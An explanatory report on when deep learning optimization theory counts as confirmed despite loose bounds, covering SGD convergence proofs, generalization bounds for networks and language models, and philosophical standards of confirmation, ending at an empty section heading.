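# When deep learning optimization theory counts as confirmed despite loose bounds

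## What does an optimization theorem promise, and why is its bound loose?

Deep learning optimization theory is the mathematical study of the procedures that train neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. A typical theorem in the field gives an upper bound on the loss, which is an expression that the loss will not exceed after a given number of steps if certain assumptions about the loss and the training procedure hold.

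The basic procedure is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of each move. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step takes too much computation in most applications, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes it on a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. A mini-batch gradient is noisy, but on average it equals the full gradient.

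Practitioners in this field usually adopt methods before theory justifies them. Most modern networks are trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales the step for each weight separately. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) notes that Adam's original convergence proof had gaps, and in 2018 Reddi and colleagues argued that Adam can diverge even on simple examples. Adam became the default anyway. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), practitioners typically choose Adam or its variant AdamW for its record in practice, without paying close attention to convergence guarantees.

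The theorems often assume that the loss is convex and smooth. A convex loss never rises above the straight line segment joining any two points on its graph, so every local minimum is global. Proofs mostly use the resulting fact that a convex loss lies on or above each of its tangents, so the slope at one point limits how far the loss can fall anywhere else. Smoothness limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point, which keeps a moderate step from overshooting.

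The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and theorems for nonconvex losses tend to guarantee only that the run reaches a point where the gradient is small on average. Such a point can still be a poor solution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the convex theory as a baseline for networks, not a full account of them.

### The textbook bound, step by step

The standard result for SGD assumes a convex loss and bounded gradients. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give the proof in a few lines. Write wₜ for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the mini-batch gradient there, w⋆ for the weights with the lowest loss (the solution) and L⋆ for that lowest loss. ‖a‖ is the length of a vector, ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two vectors, and E is the average over the random choice of mini-batches. Each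 step of SGD is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

The proof follows the squared distance to the solution. Expanding the square gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² = ‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w⋆⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖²

Now take averages. Since gₜ equals the true gradient on average, convexity makes the inner product at least as large as the excess loss, L(wₜ) − L⋆. The bounded-gradient assumption makes the average of ‖gₜ‖² at most G². So

E‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² ≤ E‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − 2η E[L(wₜ) − L⋆] + η²G²

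A step thus brings the weights closer to the solution in proportion to how bad the current loss is, minus a fixed penalty. Add up this inequality over T steps. The intermediate distances cancel, and what remains is the starting distance D = ‖w₀ − w⋆‖ and the final distance. The final distance cannot be negative, so the proof drops it:

2η Σ E[L(wₜ) − L⋆] ≤ D² + Tη²G²

Divide by 2ηT. The left side becomes the average excess loss over the run. By convexity, the loss at the average of the weights is no larger than the average of the losses, so for the averaged iterate w̄, the mean of all the weights visited,

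E[L(w̄)] − L⋆ ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

A larger learning rate shrinks the term with D² and swells the term with G²: the run covers ground faster but settles at a higher loss. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, note that the same trade-off appears in real network training. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at η = D/(G√T). Each term is then DG/(2√T), and the bound becomes

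E[L(w̄)] − L⋆ ≤ DG/√T

Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound holds on average over the random mini-batches, so an unlucky run can exceed it. It also applies to the weights averaged over training, whereas practitioners normally keep the final weights. Bounds for the final weights exist too, and they matter later in this report for language models.

A practitioner knows only one of the three quantities on the right, the number of steps T. D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, which nobody can measure before finding the solution. G is a cap on the size of the mini-batch gradient. Gradients can be recorded during a run, but the theorem requires a cap that holds at every setting of the weights. As Shulgin points out, no such cap exists even for a plain quadratic loss with unrestricted weights. Yet the recommended learning rate depends on both D and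 G.

The usefulness of the bound depends heavily on the values of G and D. Suppose G is 1 and the run lasts a million steps. If D is 100, the averaged weights are guaranteed to come within 0.1 of the lowest possible loss, which is useful. If D is 10,000, they are only guaranteed to come within 10. A language model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 words has a loss of about 10.8, so a margin of 10 is nearly vacuous, meaning that it rules out almost nothing.

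Setting η = 1/√T doesn't require knowing D or G, and the bound becomes (D² + G²)/(2√T). Its value is still unknown, but it falls in proportion to 1/√T, as before, where T is the training time.

### Where the slack comes from

A bound is loose when the true loss ends up far below it. This happens partly because the theorem must hold for every loss in a class, including the hardest one to optimize. Worst-case analysis has long given pessimistic results in computer science. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of the simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for optimizing a linear function under linear constraints. It routinely solves problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. The ellipsoid method, the first with a good worst-case guarantee,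 is not competitive with the simplex method in practice.

The bound DG/√T may be loose for one problem and still be the best possible for its class. *No quantum speedup over gradient descent for non-smooth convex optimization* (2020) gives a version of gradient descent that gets within ε of the lowest loss after (DG/ε)² queries, and a matching lower bound that also covers randomized methods. A better proof therefore cannot improve the rate for the whole class.

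The error on a single problem can be far smaller than the bound. For example, the loss (G/2D)w² for one weight w between −D and D, continued outside by straight lines of slope ±G, is convex and has a gradient no larger than G in magnitude. Suppose gradient descent starts at w = D and uses exact gradients with step size η = D/(G√T), the value that minimizes the bound. Each step multiplies w by 1 − 1/√T, and after T steps the averaged weight has an excess loss of about DG/(2T). For T = 10,000, this is DG/20,000, which is 200 times smaller than the bound of DG/100. The error also shrinks faster than the bound as T grows, at a rate of 1/T rather than 1/√T.

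The proof loses this factor of 200 in three steps, each using an inequality that discards information. Replacing every gradient by the cap G loses a factor of about 2, because gradients in the bowl shrink as w nears the bottom. Replacing the curved loss by its tangent loses another factor of 2. The remaining factor of 50 is lost when the proof replaces the loss at the averaged weight with the average of the losses. The bound also discards information about noise. *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves the same DG/√T for gradients with no randomness, so the formula reflects the benefit of a larger mini-batch only through its effect on G.

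Some proofs give a bound that is loose even for the hardest problem in the class. For gradient descent on smooth convex losses, the textbook bound on the final error is βD²/(2T), where β is the smoothness limit. In *Performance of first-order methods for smooth convex minimization* (2012), Drori and Teboulle treated finding the worst case as an optimization problem, searching over all such losses for the one that leaves the largest final error. At the usual learning rate, that error is about half the textbook bound, and they exhibited a loss that attains it. *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (2015) reports that theory usually supplies only an upper bound, and that a method's exact worst-case performance is usually unknown.

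Writing a bound in O-notation leaves out more information. A quantity is O(1/√T) if it stays below c/√T for some constant c once T is large enough. The notation doesn't specify c or how large T must be, and it omits D and G from the bound above. Comparing methods by their rates alone can therefore be misleading. An error of 1,000/T has a better rate than an error of 1/√T, but it is larger until the run passes a million steps.

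Asymptotic results, which hold only in a limit, can be weaker still. A proof that the error tends to zero, with no rate, allows an error of 1/ln(ln T) after T steps, which is still about 0.33 when T is a billion. *Gradient Descent-Type Methods* (2022) notes that much of the classical literature proved convergence in this form. Some of the best-known theorems about neural networks hold as the width of the network, rather than training time, goes to infinity. Without a rate, they imply nothing definite about a network of any particular width.

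### Narrow scope is a different problem

When a bound is loose, the loss still stays below it, though the number is unhelpful. A theorem of narrow scope may be exact and yet not apply to the case at hand. Two such restrictions on scope come up repeatedly in the theory of training.

A theorem about full-batch gradient descent describes the path training takes when each step uses all 50,000 images in a dataset. The actual run uses 128 random images per step, so it follows a different path.

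A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A tabular policy stores separate numbers for every state and action, so changing one entry doesn't affect its behaviour in other states. But a neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update meant for one state also changes what it does in others.

A sharper proof can tighten a loose bound, but applying the bound where the theorem's assumptions fail requires either a new theorem or some reason to think that the behaviour carries over. The bound DG/√T has both problems for neural networks, because the loss is not convex and the constants D and G are unknown.

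The two also occur together in research on Muon, a recent optimizer for large models that updates each weight matrix as a unit. In *Gluon*, Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025) found that the scope of earlier convergence proofs for Muon and its relative Scion did not match practice. The proofs analysed either a single layer or one joint update of the whole network, while the working software updates layer by layer. They also assumed one smoothness limit for all layers and prescribed learning rates far smaller than those that work. Riabinin and colleagues gave each layer its own limit and let it grow with the gradient. The resulting learning rates were close to those that Scion's developers had already found by tuning. This is encouraging, but the tuned values were known in advance, and the layer constants were measured from training runs.

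### Two uses for a theorem

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, distinguish a scientific and an engineering use of convergence theorems. In the scientific use, researchers prove that an existing optimizer such as AdamW converges, to explain why it works. In the engineering use, they choose the optimizer with the smallest upper bound from a family of optimizers. Choosing η = D/(G√T) is a small example. A larger one is AdaGrad, which adapts its learning rate to past gradients. It was derived this way and later inspired Adam.

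The learning rate that minimizes a bound may not be the one that minimizes the loss. In the bowl above, a learning rate of D/G reaches the bottom in a single step. For a run of 10,000 steps, the rate that minimizes the bound is 100 times smaller. At D/G, the bound guarantees only a loss of about DG/2, which is the loss at the start, so a designer who trusted it would reject the best rate. Bounds can still help people design algorithms when the numbers are badly wrong. Roughgarden Roughgarden considers worst-case analysis poor at predicting performance on many complex problems, but credits it with prompting thousands of new algorithms over half a century, many of them useful.

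A new optimizer that trains networks well is useful to a designer, whatever the status of the theorem behind it. But its success may be partly luck, so that success alone does not justify using the same theory to design the next optimizer. For the theorem to explain the success, Tran and colleagues require that the inequalities in its proof hold at least approximately in the network under study, which can be checked by measurement. The bound itself is also hard to test. If D and G can take any value, almost any loss curve lies below DG/√T for some choice of the two, so it is not obvious what kind of training run would count against the theory.

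## Can a bound with unknown constants be tested?

An upper bound, such as the bound DG/√T on the excess loss of SGD, excludes only results above it. A training run that goes well therefore cannot count against the bound, and we need to know D and G to tell whether a bad run violates it.

Researchers draw a testable prediction without knowing D and G by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that the theorem does not contain. Usually they assume that the real excess loss has the same shape as the bound, so it falls in proportion to 1/√T.

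### A worked example

Suppose SGD runs for 10,000 steps at the recommended learning rate, and the averaged weights end with an excess loss of 0.05. The bound is then DG/√10,000, or DG/100.

If DG is 1, the bound is 0.01, and the observed excess loss of 0.05 is five times as large. The theorem has been proved, so if the average excess loss is above the bound, an assumption must be false: the loss may not be convex, some gradients may exceed G, or D may be larger than assumed. One run is not conclusive, because the theorem bounds only the average over random mini-batches. But excess loss cannot be negative, so if its average is at most 0.01, the chance that a run reaches 0.05 is at most 1 in 5. The chance that three independent runs all reach 0.05 is then at most 1 in 125.

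If DG is 100, the bound is 1, and a loss of 0.05 satisfies it, as would a loss of 0.9 or 0.0001. The theorem rules out only an average above 1.

If DG is unknown, the result implies only that DG is at least 5, taking 0.05 as typical. Suppose a second run of 40,000 steps ends at 0.04, only slightly lower. The bound still holds for both runs if DG is 8. In general, the largest product of a run's excess loss and the square root of its length is a value of DG that fits every run so far. Only an endless series of longer runs in which this product grew without limit would contradict the bound.

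The auxiliary hypothesis changes this by assuming that the excess loss equals A/√T for some constant A. The run of 10,000 steps fixes A at 5, and quadrupling T should then halve the excess loss, to 0.025 at 40,000 steps and 0.0125 at 160,000. An excess loss of 0.04 at 40,000 steps now counts as a failed prediction. So does an excess loss of 0.0125 at 40,000 steps, although it is better than predicted and the bound permits it.

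The theorem does not imply this hypothesis. The quadratic bowl in the previous section satisfies every assumption of the theorem, yet its excess loss falls as 1/T, so quadrupling the length of the run divides the excess loss by four. A failed prediction therefore refutes the hypothesis about the shape but not the theorem. A successful prediction supports the hypothesis, and how much it also supports the theorem depends on one's account of confirmation.

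### Fixing the constants with early runs

An experimenter who does not know D and G can still preserve the bound's dependence on T by setting the learning rate proportional to 1/√T, so that a run four times longer uses half the learning rate. The starting weights, data and batch size must stay the same, because otherwise D and G could change between runs.

Excess loss is also hard to observe, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss L⋆ of a real network. The hypothesis becomes that the loss equals L⋆ + A/√T, and fitting its two constants takes two runs. Suppose the loss is 3.050 after 10,000 steps and 3.025 after 40,000. Then A = 5 and L⋆ = 3.000, and the predicted loss at 160,000 steps is 3.0125. Another formula, L⋆ + B/T, fits the same two runs exactly with L⋆ at about 3.017, but predicts 3.019 at 160,000 steps. A third run can separate the two formulas only if the random variation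 between runs is well below 0.006. Each extra constant requires another run to fit, which matters for the fitted constants in learning-rate theory.

### Vacuous and non-vacuous generalization bounds

If the trouble with DG/√T is its unknown constants, a bound with measurable terms and a value close to the truth might seem predictive. Researchers can check this with generalization bounds, which limit a trained network's error on new data, because many of them can be computed from the network and its training set. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A typical bound on it grows with some measure of the network's complexity and shrinks as the number n of training examples increases.

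Two classical measures describe the complexity of a whole class of networks. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and the Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. For large networks, both usually give vacuous bounds, which put the error rate below some figure above 100%. Khodak (2025), in *Science of Deep Learning*, a university lecture, describes a common defence, which is to ignore the values of the bounds and trust the measures as a guide to which networks generalize well.

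Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged this defence in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network classified every training image and about 86% of new images correctly. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network again fitted every training label, but its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about chance.

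A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples has the same value for the true labels and the random labels. To hold for the random labels, it must be at least about 90%, so even a sharper proof would leave it nearly useless for the true labels, where the error was 14%. The classical measures also fail as a rough guide. Khodak compares two networks on CIFAR-10. The larger one, with 36.5 million weights and more capacity to overfit, reached 96.2% accuracy, while the smaller one, with 1.7 million weights, reached 93.6%.

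A useful bound must therefore depend on the data. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with far more weights than training examples. They used a method called PAC-Bayes, which bounds the average error of a network with randomly drawn weights. Before training, one fixes a distribution P over the weights. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, spread around the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, in a simplified form,

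error of Q on new data ≤ error of Q on training data + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. If many weight settings near the trained ones work about equally well, Q can be broad, which keeps the divergence small and the bound low.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. For one network, the divergence was 5,144 and the training error of Q was 2.8%. The formula above gives a bound of about 24%, and a sharper version they used gives 16.1%. The measured error on new digits was 3.4%. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, while the measured errors ranged from 3.2% to 3.5%. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so the bound should be vacuous for them, and it was, at 135%.

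So the bound separates real learning from memorization, which the classical measures could not do. But it applies to a network with random noise added to its weights, not to the exact network that SGD produced. It also ranks the six networks poorly. The one with the lowest measured error has the second-highest bound, though the errors are so close that this is weak evidence against the bound.

### A bound with the wrong shape

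In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter tested how several bounds change with the number of training examples, n. These bounds depend on norms, which measure how large the weights are or how far they moved during training, instead of on the number of weights. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits with different values of n and stopped every run at the same quality of fit. The error on new digits fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Quadrupling the dataset thus cut the error by about 45% but multiplied the bounds by at least about 2.6.

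The bounds grew with more data because the norms in the numerator grew faster than the √n in the denominator. No choice of constant changes this. The bounds remain true, since the errors stay below them, but the hypothesis that the error changes with n as the bounds do is false for these networks. The experiment used a single image per step, and the mismatch was smaller with larger mini-batches.

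Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds, which limits the gap for every network in a class at once. They constructed a simple classifier to show how this technique can fail. Each input has a few coordinates that indicate its class and a great many that contain only noise. Training learns the useful coordinates, but it also adds the noise of every training example to the weights. The noise in new examples barely overlaps with this sum, so the classifier makes almost no errors on them.

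Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example produces a dataset that is just as probable as the original, yet the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover such datasets, so it is nearly vacuous even when it considers only classifiers that training would produce. Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar reversed dataset for a wide neural network trained on points from two nested spheres. Their result proves that uniform convergence can fail, but it does not cover networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

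### Do the measures rank networks correctly?

Multiplying a bound by 1,000 makes it useless as a guarantee but doesn't change how it ranks networks. A vacuous bound could therefore still predict which of two networks will generalize better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested how well more than 40 measures, some from bounds and some from experiments, predict this ranking. The study varied seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, with three values for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, all trained to about the same training loss. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000.

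Each measure's score is Kendall's τ, computed over every pair of networks. τ is 1 if the measure always assigns the higher value to the network with the larger generalization gap, 0 if the measure does no better than chance, and −1 if it is always wrong. A τ of 0.48 means that the measure orders about 74% of pairs correctly.

A high τ can be misleading because a setting such as depth may change both the measure and the gap without any link between the two. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed Ψ by comparing networks that differ in only one setting, then averaging the results over the seven settings. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth but was otherwise random would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

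| Measure in the study by Jiang and colleagues | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case change to the weights, scaled to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case change to the weights, original bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every path through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound (random changes to the weights) | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
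| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The best measures are based on how much one can change the trained weights before the training error reaches 10%. The spectral bound, which uses the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input, put most pairs of networks in the wrong order. The bound for worst-case changes to the weights is always looser than the PAC-Bayes bound for random changes, yet it ranked the networks better.

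*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging. A measure that is right in nine situations out of ten and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of only 10%, but the tenth shows that something is wrong with the theory behind it. The researchers compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, and trained ten networks for each setting. They scored each of 24 measures by its worst result. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change for at least one pair of settings.

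This is a harsh standard, because a theory can be useful within limits. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this and looked for those limits by examining each kind of change separately. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth rose from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Width was hard to test because it changed the generalization gap by more than the random variation between runs in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

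### Bounds for language models

Since then, researchers have extended non-vacuous bounds to much larger networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first ones for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights, but the models had to be compressed so severely that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted the tokens in the training data (words or parts of words) instead of the documents, which are far fewer. This required less compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights, whose compressed versions still wrote good text.

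To count as non-vacuous, a bound for a language model usually has to beat only uniform guessing among all tokens, which can be a low standard. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, just below the 15.62 bits of a uniform guess among some 50,000 tokens. The measured loss was 7.37 bits. The bound guarantees performance equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 tokens, while the measured loss is equivalent to guessing among about 165. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous, although the measured loss was the same.

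Work on such bounds continues. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies them to the choice of prompts but describes non-vacuous bounds for language models as hard to obtain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program can check the model's answers.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, defends these bounds as explanations and not only as guarantees. Wilson's simplest example limits the error on new data by the training error plus a term for how far one can compress the network. If the compressed file has K bits, the bound is, apart from a small correction,

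error on new data ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Every term in the bound is measurable. Suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 training images. Guaranteeing an error below 20% with 95% confidence would require compressing the network to about 5,700 bits, or 700 bytes. A network with 1.6 million weights normally occupies more than 50 million bits, so a low bound requires a very large network to contain a very simple solution. Wilson says such solutions exist, citing a 2022 bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%. Wilson adds that these bounds pass the random-label test and that recent ones become tighter for larger models, which fits the success of large networks.

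Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, judge the same kind of bound less favourably. They checked whether measures stay stable under changes to training that barely affect the error. For one network trained on images of clothing, switching from SGD to Adam moved the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error hardly changed. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it had nearly the same values for three image datasets of very different difficulty. They report that both terms of the tightest existing compression bound, from the 2022 work that Wilson cites, also fail.

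One bound in Zhang and Louis's tests was both tight and sensitive to the difficulty of the dataset. It uses the probability that random weights would fit the training data. But it does not depend on the optimizer, so it cannot predict the effect of changing optimizers. Zhang and Louis also cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) for a proof that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with many more weights than they need.

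A 2026 blog post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, still calls the results of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter damning for uniform convergence and older PAC-Bayes methods. Wilson agrees that the classical measures fail, so much of the remaining dispute is about which network a bound covers. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, deleting the noise from the weights gives a classifier with a low bound, but that bound does not explain why the original classifier generalizes. They suspect that compression may do something similar in deep networks. This objection is weaker when compression is milder, as it was in the later of the two papers on language models.

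Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, prioritise theories that make accurate, falsifiable predictions about average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds.

### Tightness, ranking and cause

A numerically tight bound need not explain anything. The easiest way to get one is to test the network on unseen data. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, 10,000 unseen digits gave an upper bound only half a percentage point above the measured error, far tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. But Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues point out that such a bound has almost no theoretical content. It implies nothing about the effect of adding a layer or collecting more data, and each new network needs a new measurement.

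A measure that ranks models correctly does better on this count, because it predicts the effect of a change, but it may still have no influence on the error. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Training finds the smallest weights that keep every example at a fixed minimum score, so small weights indicate a wide margin, and a bound based on their size can match the error well. But multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger without changing any classification, so the size of the weights reflects the margin but does not itself affect the error.

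Zhang and Louis similarly proved that, when a network's outputs do not depend on the overall scale of its weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. Measures based on weight size can therefore rise by orders of magnitude with no change in the error.

To test whether a term in a bound causes the effect, an experimenter has to change that term and keep the rest fixed. Predicting a long run from a short one with A/√T tests only the dependence on T, not whether D and G affect the loss as the formula suggests. To test the dependence on D, an experimenter could take a convex problem with a known solution, start twice as far from the solution, double the learning rate as the formula recommends, and check whether the excess loss doubles.

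## Which kinds of success confirm a theory?

Philosophers of science have proposed several standards for deciding when a successful test supports a theory. They disagree even about small cases, such as the pair of training runs in the previous section. Fitted to those runs, the formula L⋆ + A/√T predicts a loss of 3.0125 after 160,000 steps, while the alternative, L⋆ + B/T, predicts about 3.019. Suppose a researcher trains for 160,000 steps and gets a loss of 3.013. For simplicity, assume also that the two earlier losses are averages over many runs, and that the losses of single 160,000-step runs have a standard deviation of 0.002.

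### New predictions and fitted constants

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, judged research programmes by whether they predict new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that such a programme has a hard core of claims that its followers keep and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme makes progress if the adjusted versions predict unexpected facts that experiments then confirm. In the example, the convex theory of SGD is the core, and the assumption that real losses follow the shape of the bound is part of the belt. The loss of 3.013 counts in the programme's favour because nobody knew it when the researcher fixed the formula. If the run had ended at 3.019, the researcher could have kept the theorem and changed the assumed shape to 1/T. That would be an accommodation,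 a fit to a result already known, and it would count in the programme's favour only if the new shape then correctly predicted something else.

It is hard to see why it should matter whether a result was known before the theory, though. Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid, was familiar long before Einstein and Smoluchowski explained it. Mayo (1996) points out in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* that scientists still took it as significant evidence for their theory.

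The philosopher John Worrall asks how a theory's free parameters, the constants it leaves open, were set, rather than when the evidence was found. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. For Worrall, the fringes support the version of the theory with that wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. If the theory then correctly predicts the result of a different experiment using the same wavelength, that result supports the wave theory itself.

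The two shorter training runs are like the fringes. They fix the constants of either formula equally well, so they favour neither shape. The 160,000-step run was not used to fix any constants. By Worrall's standard, it would support the square-root formula just as strongly if it had been recorded a year before the formula was proposed, provided nobody needed it to choose the formula. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall explicitly denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself.

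Building a hypothesis from data is sometimes legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Colin Howson's example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. If 30% of a large number of random draws are black, the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black is well supported, even though it came straight from the draws. This works because the model of random draws is trustworthy, whereas in the training example the shape of the curve is what is in doubt.

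Extra constants also allow a formula to fit noise. A researcher who has seen all three losses can fit L⋆ + C/Tᵖ, which has three constants and passes through all three points exactly, with p at about 0.53. If the longest run had ended one standard deviation higher or lower, at 3.015 or 3.011, the fit would still have been exact, with p at 0.66 or 0.42. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober base their case for prediction on this danger of overfitting, because a formula fixed before the data were seen cannot have been fitted to their noise.

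### Would the test have exposed a false theory?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that the severity of a test matters, not the novelty of the prediction. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would probably have agreed less well if it were false. New predictions often provide severe tests, but known data can too. When a teacher calculates a class's average exam score, the claim about the average comes entirely from the scores, yet a false claim could not have matched them.

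A single run can test one claim severely and another weakly. If the loss followed the 1/T formula, only about one run in 500 would end at 3.013 or lower, so the claim that the loss does not follow that formula has passed a severe test. But if the loss fell as 1/T^0.6, the average result would be about 3.014, and 29% of runs would end at 3.013 or lower. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the exponent is exactly one half.

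The way a researcher finds a formula also affects how severe the test is. Suppose the researcher had tried 20 formulas on the two shorter runs, that the formulas' predictions for the longest run were spaced 0.001 apart across the plausible range, and that the researcher had reported only the one that matched. One of the 20 would be bound to come within 0.0005 of any plausible result, so the match would barely test the formula.

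Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently in different cases, and Mayo answers that the definitions express one idea. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* argues that severity need not converge as data accumulate unless the threshold for passing changes with the sample size. For theories of training, a bigger practical difficulty is knowing what would happen if the theory were false. The figure of one in 500 was easy to calculate because the 1/T formula makes a definite prediction, but a broad theory of deep learning could be false in ways nobody has thought of.

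### Comparing hypotheses by likelihood

Bayesians avoid this difficulty by comparing two definite hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying someone's prior odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the data.

If results vary between runs according to a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is exp[(z₀² − z₁²)/2], where z₁ and z₀ are the result's distances from the square-root and 1/T predictions, in standard deviations. Here z₁ is 0.25 and z₀ is 2.875, so the ratio is about 60 in favour of the square root. Someone who thought the two formulas equally likely should now favour the square root by about 60 to 1, while someone who had favoured 1/T by 100 to 1 should still favour it slightly.

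The ratio depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. The same result favours the square-root formula by more than 60 million to 1 over the hypothesis that the loss stays at 3.025 after 40,000 steps. It favours neither the formula nor the curve with the fitted exponent, because that curve fits at least as well. Mayo (2022), in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, makes this objection by citing the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always the rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". The ratio also doesn't reflect any search for a match, because it is 60 whether the researcher tried one formula or 20.

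Bayesians can reply that a formula suggested by a theorem deserves higher starting odds than one picked from 20. The disagreement is then about the starting odds, which makes it harder to settle. Bayesians also have trouble with evidence that everyone already knows, because its probability is 1 and so, strictly, it cannot raise the probability of any theory. Howson's remedy is to ask how likely the theory would have seemed to someone who did not know the evidence. Deep learning theorists need some remedy like this, since much of what they explain was already known.

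The standards give different verdicts when the history of the example changes:

| How the researcher got the formula | Lakatos | Worrall | Mayo | Likelihood ratio against 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed it before the longest run | Supports it | Supports it | Severe test against 1/T | 60 |
| Fixed it without using the longest run, whose result was already known | No new prediction | Supports it | Severe test against 1/T | 60 |
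| Picked it from 20 because it matched | No new prediction | Needs independent support | Poor test | 60 |
| Fitted the exponent to all three results | No new prediction | Needs independent support | Poor test of the exponent | 62 |

Evidence that supports the formula does not automatically support the theorem. In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis quotes Worrall's complaint that any core idea can be made part of a system with the right consequences. A different theory that assumed the same shape would also have predicted 3.0125.

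### When is a false assumption harmless?

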